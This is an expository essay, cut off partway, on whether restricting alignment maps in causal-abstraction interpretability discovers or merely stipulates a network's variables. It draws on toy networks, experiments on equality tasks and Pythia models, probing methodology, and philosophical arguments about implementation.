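# Whether restricting alignment maps discovers a model's variables or stipulates them

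## Alignment maps, and what it would mean to discover a variable

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Anyone who has the network's weights can record and change every intermediate number, but there are too many numbers to understand. Researchers therefore propose a simpler algorithm with a few named intermediate quantities, and claim that the network carries it out. This implies that some quantity inside the network stands for, say, "these two inputs are equal". To test the claim, researchers have to specify which of the network's numbers make up that quantity, and the result depends on how freely they may combine the numbers. Does limiting that freedom help them find quantities the network has, or does it settle by convention what counts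 as one?

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using fixed weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. The network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons, and the proposed algorithm is one whose high-level variables are its intermediate quantities. An intervention overrides one variable's rule by holding that variable at a chosen value and letting everything downstream recompute.

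Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use these notions to define when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Suppose τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention I that τ can translate,

τ( N[I](x) ) = A[τ(I)]( τ(x) ),

where N[I] is the network under the intervention and A[τ(I)] is the algorithm under its translation. One may run the network and then translate, or translate and then run the algorithm, and the result must be the same. Agreement on ordinary inputs is much weaker, since many different algorithms share one input–output behaviour.

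### One swap on two numbers

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to do by hand. The algorithm takes two truth values, p and q, copies them into variables V1 and V2, and outputs "V1 and V2". The network takes the same inputs as 0s and 1s and has two hidden neurons:

H1 = cos 20° · x1 − sin 20° · x2
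H2 = sin 20° · x1 + cos 20° · x2
O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

It answers "true" when O is above zero, and it is right on all four inputs. Does it have the variable V1?

H1 is the natural first candidate for V1. On the input (0, 1), the output O is −1.2. Raising H1 to 1.34 increases O to 0.48, which flips the answer to "true". But H1 doesn't equal 1.34 on any of the four inputs, so it is hard to say which value of V1 that number should represent. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the replacement value from another run. The analyst picks a base input and a source input, replaces the part of the base activation said to carry the variable with its value on the source input, and runs the rest of the network.

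In this example, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the algorithm, the swap makes V1 true, V2 is already true, and the answer should be "true". The table shows the same swap in the network, once on the raw neurons and once after rotating the activation by −20°.

| Step | Swap neuron H1 directly | Rotate by −20°, then swap |
|---|---|---|
| Base activation | (−0.34, 0.94) | (−0.34, 0.94) |
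| Source activation | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Base in the new coordinates | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) |
| Source in the new coordinates | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) |
| Base with its first coordinate replaced | (0.60, 0.94) | (1, 1) |
| Mapped back to neurons | (0.60, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| O, and the answer | −0.26, false | 0.08, true |

The rotated swap gives the right answer, unlike the direct swap. This is because the first layer's weights rotate the input by 20°, so rotating the activation back by 20° recovers the two inputs, each in its own coordinate.

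The rotation here is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activation in new coordinates. The analyst treats some of these coordinates as carrying a variable of the algorithm. The map has to be invertible because the network can continue its computation only from an activation in the original coordinates. In larger layers, most of the new coordinates usually carry none of the algorithm's variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the subspace that analysts set aside for these remaining coordinates.

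Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The toy network has sixteen pairings of base and source. With the weights above, swapping H1 gives the predicted output in fifteen of them, about 94%, and swapping after the rotation does so in all sixteen. The single failure refutes exact abstraction under the first map. But 94% would look respectable for a network trained on a complicated task, where Geiger and colleagues do not expect perfect scores.

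The failed map also shows that being able to read a variable off an activation doesn't guarantee that changing it there will have the predicted effect. H1 is above 0.5 exactly when p is true, so an observer could read p off that one neuron without error. The swap still fails because a little of q is mixed into H1 and a little of p into H2, and the output depends on both neurons.

### Fitting a map by gradient descent

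Nobody can guess the right angle in a layer with hundreds of neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the map instead. The analyst first fixes the algorithm, the layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable will get. The program then draws a base input b and a source input s, and forms the new activation

h′ = R⁻¹( P₀ R h_b + P₁ R h_s ),

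where R is a rotation matrix, P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. The network runs on from h′. The algorithm undergoes the matching swap, and a loss function measures how far the two outputs lie apart. Gradient descent adjusts R a little to reduce the loss, and the procedure repeats over many pairs. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout; only the map changes.

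*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many coordinates a variable should get, using an adjustable mask. This removes one of the settings the analyst would otherwise choose by hand.

The training signal deserves some suspicion because it rewards any map that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's, whatever the reason for the match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that users of the method generally take a low loss as sufficient evidence that the algorithm abstracts the network. The strength of that evidence depends on how many maps were available to the search.

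### Four map families

A map family is the set of alignment maps an analysis may use. Each common family corresponds to an assumption about how networks encode information.

The identity family leaves the activation as it is, so the only remaining choice is which neurons go with which variable. It presupposes that neurons are the natural units of a network, a view that Sutter and colleagues list as the privileged bases hypothesis. Some indirect evidence supports this view, such as individual neurons with unusually large activations. But researchers observed long ago that single neurons often help represent several unrelated concepts, which counts against it.

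Linear maps, in practice mostly rotations, allow a variable to lie along any direction or flat subspace of the activation space. They rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) repeats the classic example that the step from "king" to "queen" runs nearly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", but reports that in realistic settings such directions seldom line up perfectly. In their 2025 account of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues worry that the linear representation hypothesis is too restrictive to build into the theory.

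Sparse maps are based on a different assumption, that a layer has many more features than neurons but only a few are active on any one input. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder, a small network, expands the activation into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the original activation from that list. Training balances the reconstruction error against a penalty on the size of the list's entries. Since the error never reaches zero in practice, a sparse autoencoder is only approximately invertible, so it is an alignment map only in a loose sense. Training also does not use the hypothesised algorithm, and the analyst matches features to variables afterwards.

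Bounded non-linear maps can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. Sutter and colleagues build theirs from reversible networks, which have an exact inverse, and bound their complexity by limiting the number and width of the layers. This assumes that a network may store a variable along a curved surface, but one no more complex than the bound allows. Some bound is necessary because, as Sutter and colleagues also prove, under fairly mild conditions unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task.

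The families overlap. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged, which is the same as rotating it by 0°, so a rotation can find anything the identity map finds. Moving to a family that contains the old one can never lower the best attainable score, although a poor search may miss that score.

### What is chosen and what is found

In this report, a variable is discovered when the map family has support independent of the result and the test could have failed. It is stipulated when an equally permitted map family would give a different verdict. The question is which definition fits the variables that researchers report after restricting their maps. Some variables might fit neither. If a map family has no independent support but every equally permitted family gives the same verdict, the variable is not stipulated, but it has not yet been discovered either.

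The toy network does well under the first definition. Its weights perform a rotation, so there is a reason to try rotations apart from the score. The test could also have failed, as it does for another network that adds its two inputs and answers "true" when the sum exceeds 1.5. That network solves the same task, but the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activation. If we swap in V1 from the source (1, 0), the algorithm answers "true" for the base (0, 1) and "false" for the base (1, 0). The network has to give the same answer for both, so no map, however complicated, can make it match the algorithm.

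Tests on larger networks rarely fail for such a clear reason. Sutter and colleagues assume that every layer preserves the full information about the input, and they think this is close to true in practice. If so, a failed test will usually be due to the limit on the maps, and the result will depend mostly on which limit is chosen. Independent support is also harder to find. Geiger and colleagues remark that looking at the weights of a small network trained to compare pairs of objects gives no insight into whether it implements the expected algorithm.

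It helps to distinguish the family of alignment maps, the map within that family, and the variable, because a researcher may choose one and discover another.

Researchers normally choose the family of alignment maps before any fitting starts. The family could instead be a finding if independent evidence about how the network encodes information supported one family over the others.

Gradient descent finds an alignment map within the family, but the family may contain several that fit. In the toy network, a rotation by −15° also passes all sixteen swaps, although its first coordinate mixes a little q into p (about 0.996p − 0.087q). The network's weights single out −20°, but the two rotations get the same score. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the alignment maps between a given network and a given algorithm are not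 unique.

A person proposes the variable, and the experiment is supposed to show whether the network has it. Where the network has it is a separate question. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that exact agreement under corresponding interventions does not establish where in the network each high-level variable sits. The −15° and −20° rotations both support the conclusion that the toy network has V1, but they place it in slightly different locations.

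A verdict can be empirical even if some of the steps leading to it are stipulated. In a worked example, Geiger and colleagues assign meanings to the intermediate neurons "by stipulation", giving whatever activation the network produces on an input the value the algorithm computes on that input. Interventions then test whether the assignment is consistent with the network's behavior. They also regard the choice of units as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. This seems right for a single family of maps with limited freedom, but it is less clear what experiment could refute a family so flexible that nearly every hypothesis passes.

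Measuring length involves both a choice and a discovery. People's choice of the metre rests on human consensus and not on facts about nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* put it, and nobody disputes this. Once the metre is fixed, we still have to find out how many metres long a rod is. According to the encyclopedia's *Measurement in Science*, a realist about measurement holds that the ratio between the rod and the standard metre has an objective value whether or not anyone measures it. Changing to feet multiplies every length by the same factor, so two rods that were equal in metres are still equal in feet.

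Choosing a map family seems unlike choosing a unit. In the toy network, going from the identity to rotations turned a "no" into a "yes", but no change of unit could change whether two rods are equal in length. One could reply that the two verdicts are compatible as long as each names its map family. "No single neuron works as V1" and "some rotated coordinate works as V1" are both true, just as a rod can measure 1 in metres and about 3.28 in feet. But people usually care about the claim that the network has the variable, with no family named, and the reply doesn't determine which family that claim refers to.

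Thermometer fluids expand at different rates when heated, and the rates are not proportional, so two temperature intervals that are equal by one fluid may be unequal by another. Ernst Mach held that no fact settles which fluid expands more uniformly until people choose a standard. Similarly, whether a network contains a variable might depend on which family of alignment maps is used, with nothing in the network to determine which family is right. Or one family might match the way the network actually encodes its variables. Choosing that family would then be a discovery about the network, and failing to find a variable with a narrower family would mean only that the search was too limited.

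## An equality network and random language models: the verdict changes with the map

To see how far a verdict depends on the map family, Sutter and colleagues changed the family and kept the rest of the analysis fixed. They went back to a task that Geiger and colleagues had studied with rotations, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. The input consists of four objects, x1 to x4, and the right answer is the truth value of

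(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4).

The answer is "true" when both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or when neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). It is "false" when only one pair matches, as in (A, B, C, C). Each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network has three layers of 16 neurons. After training on about a million examples, it answered over 99% of new inputs correctly.

Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms. All of them solve the task, and they differ only in their intermediate variables:

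- "Both equality relations" has two variables, "x1 equals x2" and "x3 equals x4", and compares them in a last step.
- "Left equality relation" has only the variable "x1 equals x2", and works out the rest in one step.
- "Identity of first argument" has a variable that holds a copy of x1, and computes the answer from this copy and the other three objects.

Each pair matches in half of the sampled inputs, so if base and source are independent, a swap should change the answer about half the time under any of the three algorithms. A map whose swaps had no effect would therefore score about 50%, which is the baseline for these scores.

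### The drop at the third layer

For the identity family, Sutter and colleagues chose the neurons for each variable greedily, adding whichever one lowered the loss most. Their linear maps were orthogonal matrices, which rotate the activation and may also reflect it. Their non-linear maps were reversible networks with ten layers of width 16. For each algorithm, they drew 1.28 million swaps for fitting and 10,000 more for the final score, and they repeated this with ten random seeds.

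The identity map generally did worst. Under linear maps, the two algorithms with equality variables scored well early in the network but substantially lower in layer 3, much as in the original experiments. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the network works out the two equalities early and has merged them into an answer by layer 3. Under non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer, which suggests instead that the two equalities are still separate in layer 3 but lie along curved surfaces that no rotation can straighten.

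So whether layer 3 has the variable "x1 equals x2" depends on the map family. Unless there is a reason to prefer one family, we are stipulating the variable at layer 3.

Untrained networks make the non-linear result harder to trust. Sutter and colleagues' most complex maps scored over 80% for "both equality relations" in layer 1 of a network with random weights. That network had learned nothing about equality, so the map must have supplied most of the match. Simpler maps scored worse on the random network, and their scores rose gradually as the network trained.

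"Identity of first argument" stayed near 50% under every family, so even a fairly complex non-linear family can give a negative result. But it is unclear whether this result reflects the network being studied or the map. Sutter and colleagues attribute it to the map. On the full set of 1.28 million swaps, their non-linear map couldn't get above 55% even on the data used to fit it. When they cut the set to 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of those right. They conclude that the reversible network used as the map was probably too small for the very intricate function that a perfect match would require, and that a larger one might have given a positive result.

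They also checked whether x1 could still be recovered from the activations. Among 1.28 million inputs, in ten repetitions, they found no two with the same activation, though the activations did move closer together. For each kind of pair, the table gives the smallest distance they found between two activations, averaged over the ten repetitions.

| | Inputs with the same two equalities | Inputs that differ in at least one equality | Inputs with different answers |
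|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 0.089 |

In the raw input, two inputs that differ in an equality are only about twice as far apart as two that don't. In layer 3, the ratio is about 45. The network represents inputs that agree on both equalities close together, whatever the objects are, and keeps the others apart. This measurement uses no alignment map, so it is independent evidence that the equalities are a better description of what the network keeps than "a copy of x1" is.

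The last column gives weak support to the first story about layer 3, in which the network is merging the equalities into an answer. In layer 1, inputs with different answers are about twice as far apart as inputs that differ only in an equality, and in layer 3 they are about six times as far apart. The support is weak because the smallest distances vary a lot between repetitions and distance doesn't show what the rest of the network uses. But this kind of evidence could favour one map family over another without relying on the scores.

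### Why a flexible enough map always succeeds

The high scores on random networks have a theoretical counterpart. Theorem 1 of Sutter and colleagues holds that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The replacement values have to come from actual runs of the network, including runs that earlier swaps have altered. The assumptions are:

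- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one. This is true of finite strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, when their weights are random and one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
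- The network is deep and wide enough to assign each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these concerns how the network arrives at its answers. A small example shows why the theorem can do without that information.

Suppose an algorithm takes two input bits, a and b. It copies a into a variable v and outputs v XOR b, which is 1 when v and b differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose also that a network solves this task and has a layer with two neurons. The first neuron is 1 when a and b differ and −1 when they are the same. The second neuron equals a. The rest of the network outputs 1 if the first neuron is positive and 0 otherwise.

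By this layer the network has finished computing the XOR. An observer could still read a off the second neuron, but nothing downstream depends on it. It seems wrong to say that the network is using a variable v at this point, and the results for linear maps support this. The source activation differs from the base activation by (0, 1) both for base 00 with source 11 and for base 01 with source 10, so under a linear map the swap shifts both base activations by the same amount. But the first swap has to raise the first neuron from −1 to above zero, and the second has to lower it from 1 to zero or below. No single shift can do both, so every linear map fails.

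An unrestricted map can succeed. It turns each activation into a code with two entries, the value of v and a label for the whole input. There are four natural codes, one for each input. Swapping in the opposite value of v gives four other codes, such as "v is 1, and the input was 00". These never occur naturally, because v is 0 whenever the input is 00. The analyst can therefore have the map send each of them to any unused activation that gives the required answer.

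| Input ab | Activation | Natural code | Code after the swap | Answer the algorithm predicts | Unused activation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−1, 0) | (0, 00) | (1, 00) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 01) | (1, 01) | 0 | (−2, 0) |
| 10 | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | (−2, 1) |
| 11 | (−1, 1) | (1, 11) | (0, 11) | 1 | (2, 1) |

Every swap now gives the predicted answer. The map is also invertible on these points, since eight different codes go to eight different activations, and one can extend it to the rest of the plane. But building the map required carrying out the algorithm. Someone had to compute v XOR b to fill in the fifth column, and then chose the activations in the sixth to match. The network supplied only the activations available for each answer.

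The general proof follows the same plan, one layer at a time. It constructs the new coordinates, including those that carry variables, so that each one alone identifies the entire input. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so each can be assigned a different point on a line. A combination of coordinates from different inputs can't be a natural code, so the map can send it anywhere.

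There also have to be enough unused activations. If an activation clearly produces a given answer, slightly different activations will produce it too, because the network is continuous. Each answer therefore has a region of uncountably many activations, while the natural activations and the swapped codes are only countable. The spare coordinate in each layer records all the earlier variables, including any changes made by swaps, so one can always work out which answer the algorithm would give.

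Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem proves that the map exists but doesn't show whether gradient descent could find it from a limited number of examples. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the equality network, because it requires countable inputs and the network's inputs are lists of real numbers, which are uncountable. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, which makes the inputs countable but also makes the number of unused activations finite.

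Even so, the example helps to explain the scores in layer 3. Checking whether two truth values are equal is XOR with the answer reversed. If the equality network has merged its two equalities by layer 3, that layer resembles the one in the example, and a flexible map could get a near-perfect score even though nothing downstream uses the separate equalities. It could also get that score if the network still used the separate equalities but encoded them along curved surfaces. Linear maps would fail in both cases, so neither the linear nor the non-linear result shows which explanation is right.

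The example may also explain why the copy of x1 was so much harder to match. To fake the equalities, a map only has to handle four groups of activations, one for each combination of the two truth values. But the copy of x1 varies continuously, and a swap should make the first pair unequal even when the new x1 differs only slightly from the old one. The map therefore has to respond to tiny differences that the network has almost erased.

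### Networks whose algorithm is known

It helps to know in advance which algorithm a network uses, and Sutter and colleagues arranged this for a related task with three pairs of objects. The answer is "true" when the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. Two algorithms solve the task. One, "And-Or", has the variables "the middle pair matches" and "at least one outer pair matches". The other, "And-Or-And", has the variables "the first two pairs both match" and "the last two pairs both match".

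They trained one network to use And-Or-And. During training they swapped fixed sets of neurons in the second layer and penalised the network whenever the result differed from the algorithm's, so that those neurons came to carry the two variables. They then froze the network and tested it for both algorithms. From the second layer on, identity and linear maps gave And-Or-And a perfect score and And-Or only about 75%. For a second network, trained to use And-Or, the same maps gave And-Or a perfect score and And-Or-And about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored at or near 100% in both networks.

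When the maps were ten-layer reversible networks, their scores did not separate the algorithm the researchers had built in from one they had not. This is better evidence against the flexible maps than the theorem is, because the maps were fitted in the ordinary way and scored on new data, and the right answer was known.

The experiment was an easy test for linear maps because the training put the variables on particular neurons, so the correct map was the identity, which is linear. If the training had put the variables on a curved surface instead, linear maps would presumably have missed them. The experiment shows that linear maps can tell algorithms apart when the encoding is linear. Whether networks without this training encode their variables linearly is still in dispute.

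### Language models that cannot do the task

In their second main experiment, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a suite of language models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana".

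The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In an ABAB sentence, the first person mentioned is the giver, so the algorithm answers with the second name. In an ABBA sentence, it answers with the first. A swap replaces half the coordinates in a middle layer with their values from another sentence. If that sentence has a different order, the model should answer with the other name.

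Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task, but Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes using non-linear maps. The alignment was perfect for every size at random initialisation, before any training, but it was lower for the two smallest models after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a narrow range of directions late in training, which would make the information harder to extract with the map.

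The theorem can't explain the result for random language models, because its fifth assumption is that the network solves the task, and these models don't. The result looks like a decisive case against flexible maps because a random model has no variable for the order of names in a sentence, or at least none that it uses.

The proof needs that assumption for runs without a swap. On those runs the map makes no difference, because encoding an activation and then decoding it gives back the same activation. If a model answers "Kristi" where the algorithm answers "Juana", no map can correct it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that an algorithm that solves a task will not abstract a network that fails it. By their own definition, then, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the random models, even though the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The score doesn't reflect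 these errors because it is measured on runs with a swap, and a random draw will almost never pair a sentence with itself, which would be equivalent to no swap.

The random models are therefore a weaker argument for stipulation than they first appear. We can reject the claim that they implement the algorithm by looking at their ordinary answers, without choosing a map family. They do show that a perfect score is not sufficient evidence of abstraction, although people tend to use the method as if it were. The verdicts that do depend on the map family concern networks that solve the task, such as the equality network in layer 3 and the two networks trained to use a known algorithm.

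A failed search is also hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random seed. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but even complex maps failed to align it with the algorithm. The researchers attributed this to poor training of the map, which they had not tuned extensively. They may well be right, since in one of their runs the loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before suddenly dropping. But if researchers can always blame a low score on the search, the score is only weak evidence against the algorithm.

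### Looking for a principled bound

The natural response to the theorem is to bound the complexity of the non-linear maps, and the results on the 410-million-parameter model suggest what such a bound would do. That model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. Eight-layer maps gave near-perfect scores at every checkpoint, including the random one. Four-layer maps did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training went on. The scores of linear maps rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

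Linear maps seem preferable here because they show the variable only once the model can do the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't formally justify it. They also note that the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may be learning some of the task too.

One could try to justify the preference by calibrating on networks where we know the right answer. A good family of maps should yield "no" for a random network and "yes" for a network trained to use the given algorithm. This test provides the kind of independent support that discovery requires, and it would rule out the eight-layer maps for Pythia and the ten-layer maps for the smaller networks.

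Calibration doesn't single out one family of maps, though. Linear, one-layer and two-layer maps all improve as the Pythia model trains, but they could still give different results for a checkpoint halfway through training. A bound that works for one model and task may be too loose for another. The untrained model might also fail for a reason unrelated to the map's complexity, since Sutter and colleagues found that even complex maps could not align with it on names missing from the fitting data.

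There is some outside support for linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable in a non-linear representation. However, most researchers have searched with linear maps, so they would be unlikely to find many such cases. Linearity may also not be strict enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which more expressive maps are more likely to pick up spurious causal pathways, and finds that some linear maps already do.

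It is also unclear what unit a complexity bound should use. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, more layers, wider layers and more coordinates per variable all tend to raise the score. It is not obvious whether a wide map with one layer is more complex than a narrow map with four, and an analyst who limits only one of these quantities can still raise the score by increasing another.

### The same problem with probes

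Researchers had already argued about this for several years with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. An accurate probe may mean that the network represents the property, or that the probe itself has learned to compute it.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks how much a probe can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk", for example, might always count as an adjective. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes, such as linear ones, were more selective than multi-layer probes and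 about as accurate. They argued that a probe's results depend on the probe as well as on the representations it is given.

But selectivity depends on the control task, and people disagreed about what makes a good one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

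The check went wrong in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8% below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. That assumption is doubtful, because each random label depends only on the word's identity, which activations usually contain.

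Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and Sutter and colleagues note that others have applied them to causal abstraction. They help compare probes or maps, but someone still has to decide how much selectivity is enough.

*Pareto Probing* (2020), whose first author, Tiago Pimentel, also co-authored the theorem, plots probes' accuracy against their complexity. It keeps every probe that no other probe beats on both, rather than choosing a single one. The resulting curve, called a Pareto frontier, shows how much accuracy is available at each level of complexity. One can then compare two networks by their whole curves or by the area under them.

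Applied to the Pythia results, this would give a sensible comparison. The trained model reaches a high score with simpler maps than the random model needs, so its curve is better. This is a real difference between the models, and it doesn't depend on choosing one map family. But showing that the variable is easier to align with one model than with the other doesn't establish whether either model has it. The researcher also still has to choose a maximum complexity, because the area under the curve would otherwise be infinite, although that choice now affects a summary number instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

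In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version of the method, the total includes the bits needed to describe the probe and to correct its mistakes. A probe that memorises its labels needs a long description, so its accuracy does little to lower the total. Voita and Titov argue that this removes the need to tune the probe's size by hand, since the total already includes the extra bits needed to describe a larger probe.

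The idea is appealing for alignment maps because the map in the XOR example amounts to a lookup table, whose description would grow very long with more inputs, whereas a rotation of two neurons needs only one angle. But the number of bits depends on the coding scheme, and a scheme that gives rotations short descriptions and curved maps long ones already favours linear representations. Even with an agreed scheme, researchers would still have to decide how long a description can be before the match should be attributed to the map rather than the network.

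*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures the description length of whole interpretations in bits. It proves that this length is at most the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and their arrangement, plus the number needed to describe the map that interprets them. The bound therefore includes the map's length, but it doesn't specify the length at which a map becomes too complex to use.

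## Two circuits with one behaviour: the conventionalist reading

Spurious matches may not always need complicated maps, which would make a bound on complexity less useful. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, gives an example whose map needs only one logic gate, yet it is still hard to say whether the match is spurious.

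The example compares two circuits that solve a version of the equality task with four binary inputs, A1 to A4. The output C is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The circuits use XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ.

Circuit M compares each pair and then compares the results:

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
C = XNOR(B1, B2)

Circuit M* makes the first comparison too, but gets from the four inputs to the answer in one separate step:

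D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
C = D2

D2 is a single gate with four inputs. Although its formula contains two comparisons, the gate doesn't have to compute either, because it outputs 1 exactly when an even number of its inputs are 1.

The two circuits agree on all 16 inputs, but they respond differently to faults. If a fault holds B1 at 0, M gives the wrong answer on the 8 inputs where A1 equals A2. If a fault holds D1 at 0, M* still gets all 16 right, because C depends only on D2. So an engineer can use faults to find out which circuit they have. It is less clear what would settle whether M* has the variable B2, "A3 equals A4".

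No wire in M* carries B2, but B2 can be computed from D1 and D2. D1 is the same as B1, and D2 is 1 only when B1 and B2 are equal. So B2 equals D1 when D2 is 1 and is the opposite of D1 when D2 is 0, which makes it XNOR(D1, D2). Replacing D2 with XNOR(D1, D2) turns the variables of M* into those of M, and replacing B2 with XNOR(B1, B2) turns them back. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such an invertible change of a whole model's variables a translation. An alignment map makes the same kind of change to one layer.

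The translation also determines how to carry out M's interventions in M*. For example, on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the intervention "set B1 to 0" overrides one rule in M. In M*, D1 has to become 0 because it is the same as B1. B2 has to stay as it was, so D2 has to become XNOR(0, B2), which equals XOR(A3, A4), the opposite of B2.

| | M, ordinary run | M, B1 set to 0 | M*, ordinary run | M*, B1 set to 0 |
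|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 in M, D1 in M* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 in M, D2 in M* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B2 as recovered by XNOR(D1, D2) | | | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both outputs change from 0 to 1. (The paper's text sets D1 to 1 at this step, apparently by a slip, since its own translation makes D1 equal to B1.)

Forcing D1 alone to 0 would be a different operation, because D2 would stay at 0 and XNOR(D1, D2) would flip to 1. In M's terms, this sets B1 to 0 and B2 to 1, and the two changes cancel in the output.

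M* resembles the two-neuron XOR network with its unused copy of one input, and linear maps fail for the same reason in both. But the map for that network was a lookup table that relied on activations no input produces. The translation for M* is one gate, and every pair of values it puts on D1 and D2 also occurs on some ordinary input. The same kind of translation would have worked for the XOR network. Neither a modest complexity bound nor a ban on unnatural activations would exclude the translation for M*.

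Geiger, Harding and Icard also build a network by hand that clearly has both variables. Two of its hidden neurons compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), which are equal exactly when x1 = x2. Another two do the same for x3 and x4. To find the variables, an analyst only has to group these neurons in pairs, without translating anything first.

In M*, by contrast, nothing compares D1 with D2, although we can both read and set B2. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. M* clearly carries information about B2. Whether it uses that information is harder to judge, because its output depends on whether A3 equals A4 only through D2, which doesn't separate that fact from whether A1 equals A2. Geiger, Harding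 and Icard conclude that in cases like M*, the representation has to be an operation that someone could perform on the circuit, not simply a set of its states.

### Rocks, clocks and dials

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, we learn nothing about a brain or a laptop from the fact that it implements some program.

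In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument. Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its states over the seven minutes s1 to s7. Now take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Let A stand for "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B for "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires.

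Chalmers objected that matching a single run isn't enough. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from A to B however it got into A, but a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it somewhere else. If the automaton has states that don't come up in this run, the rock would also have to follow the rules for those.

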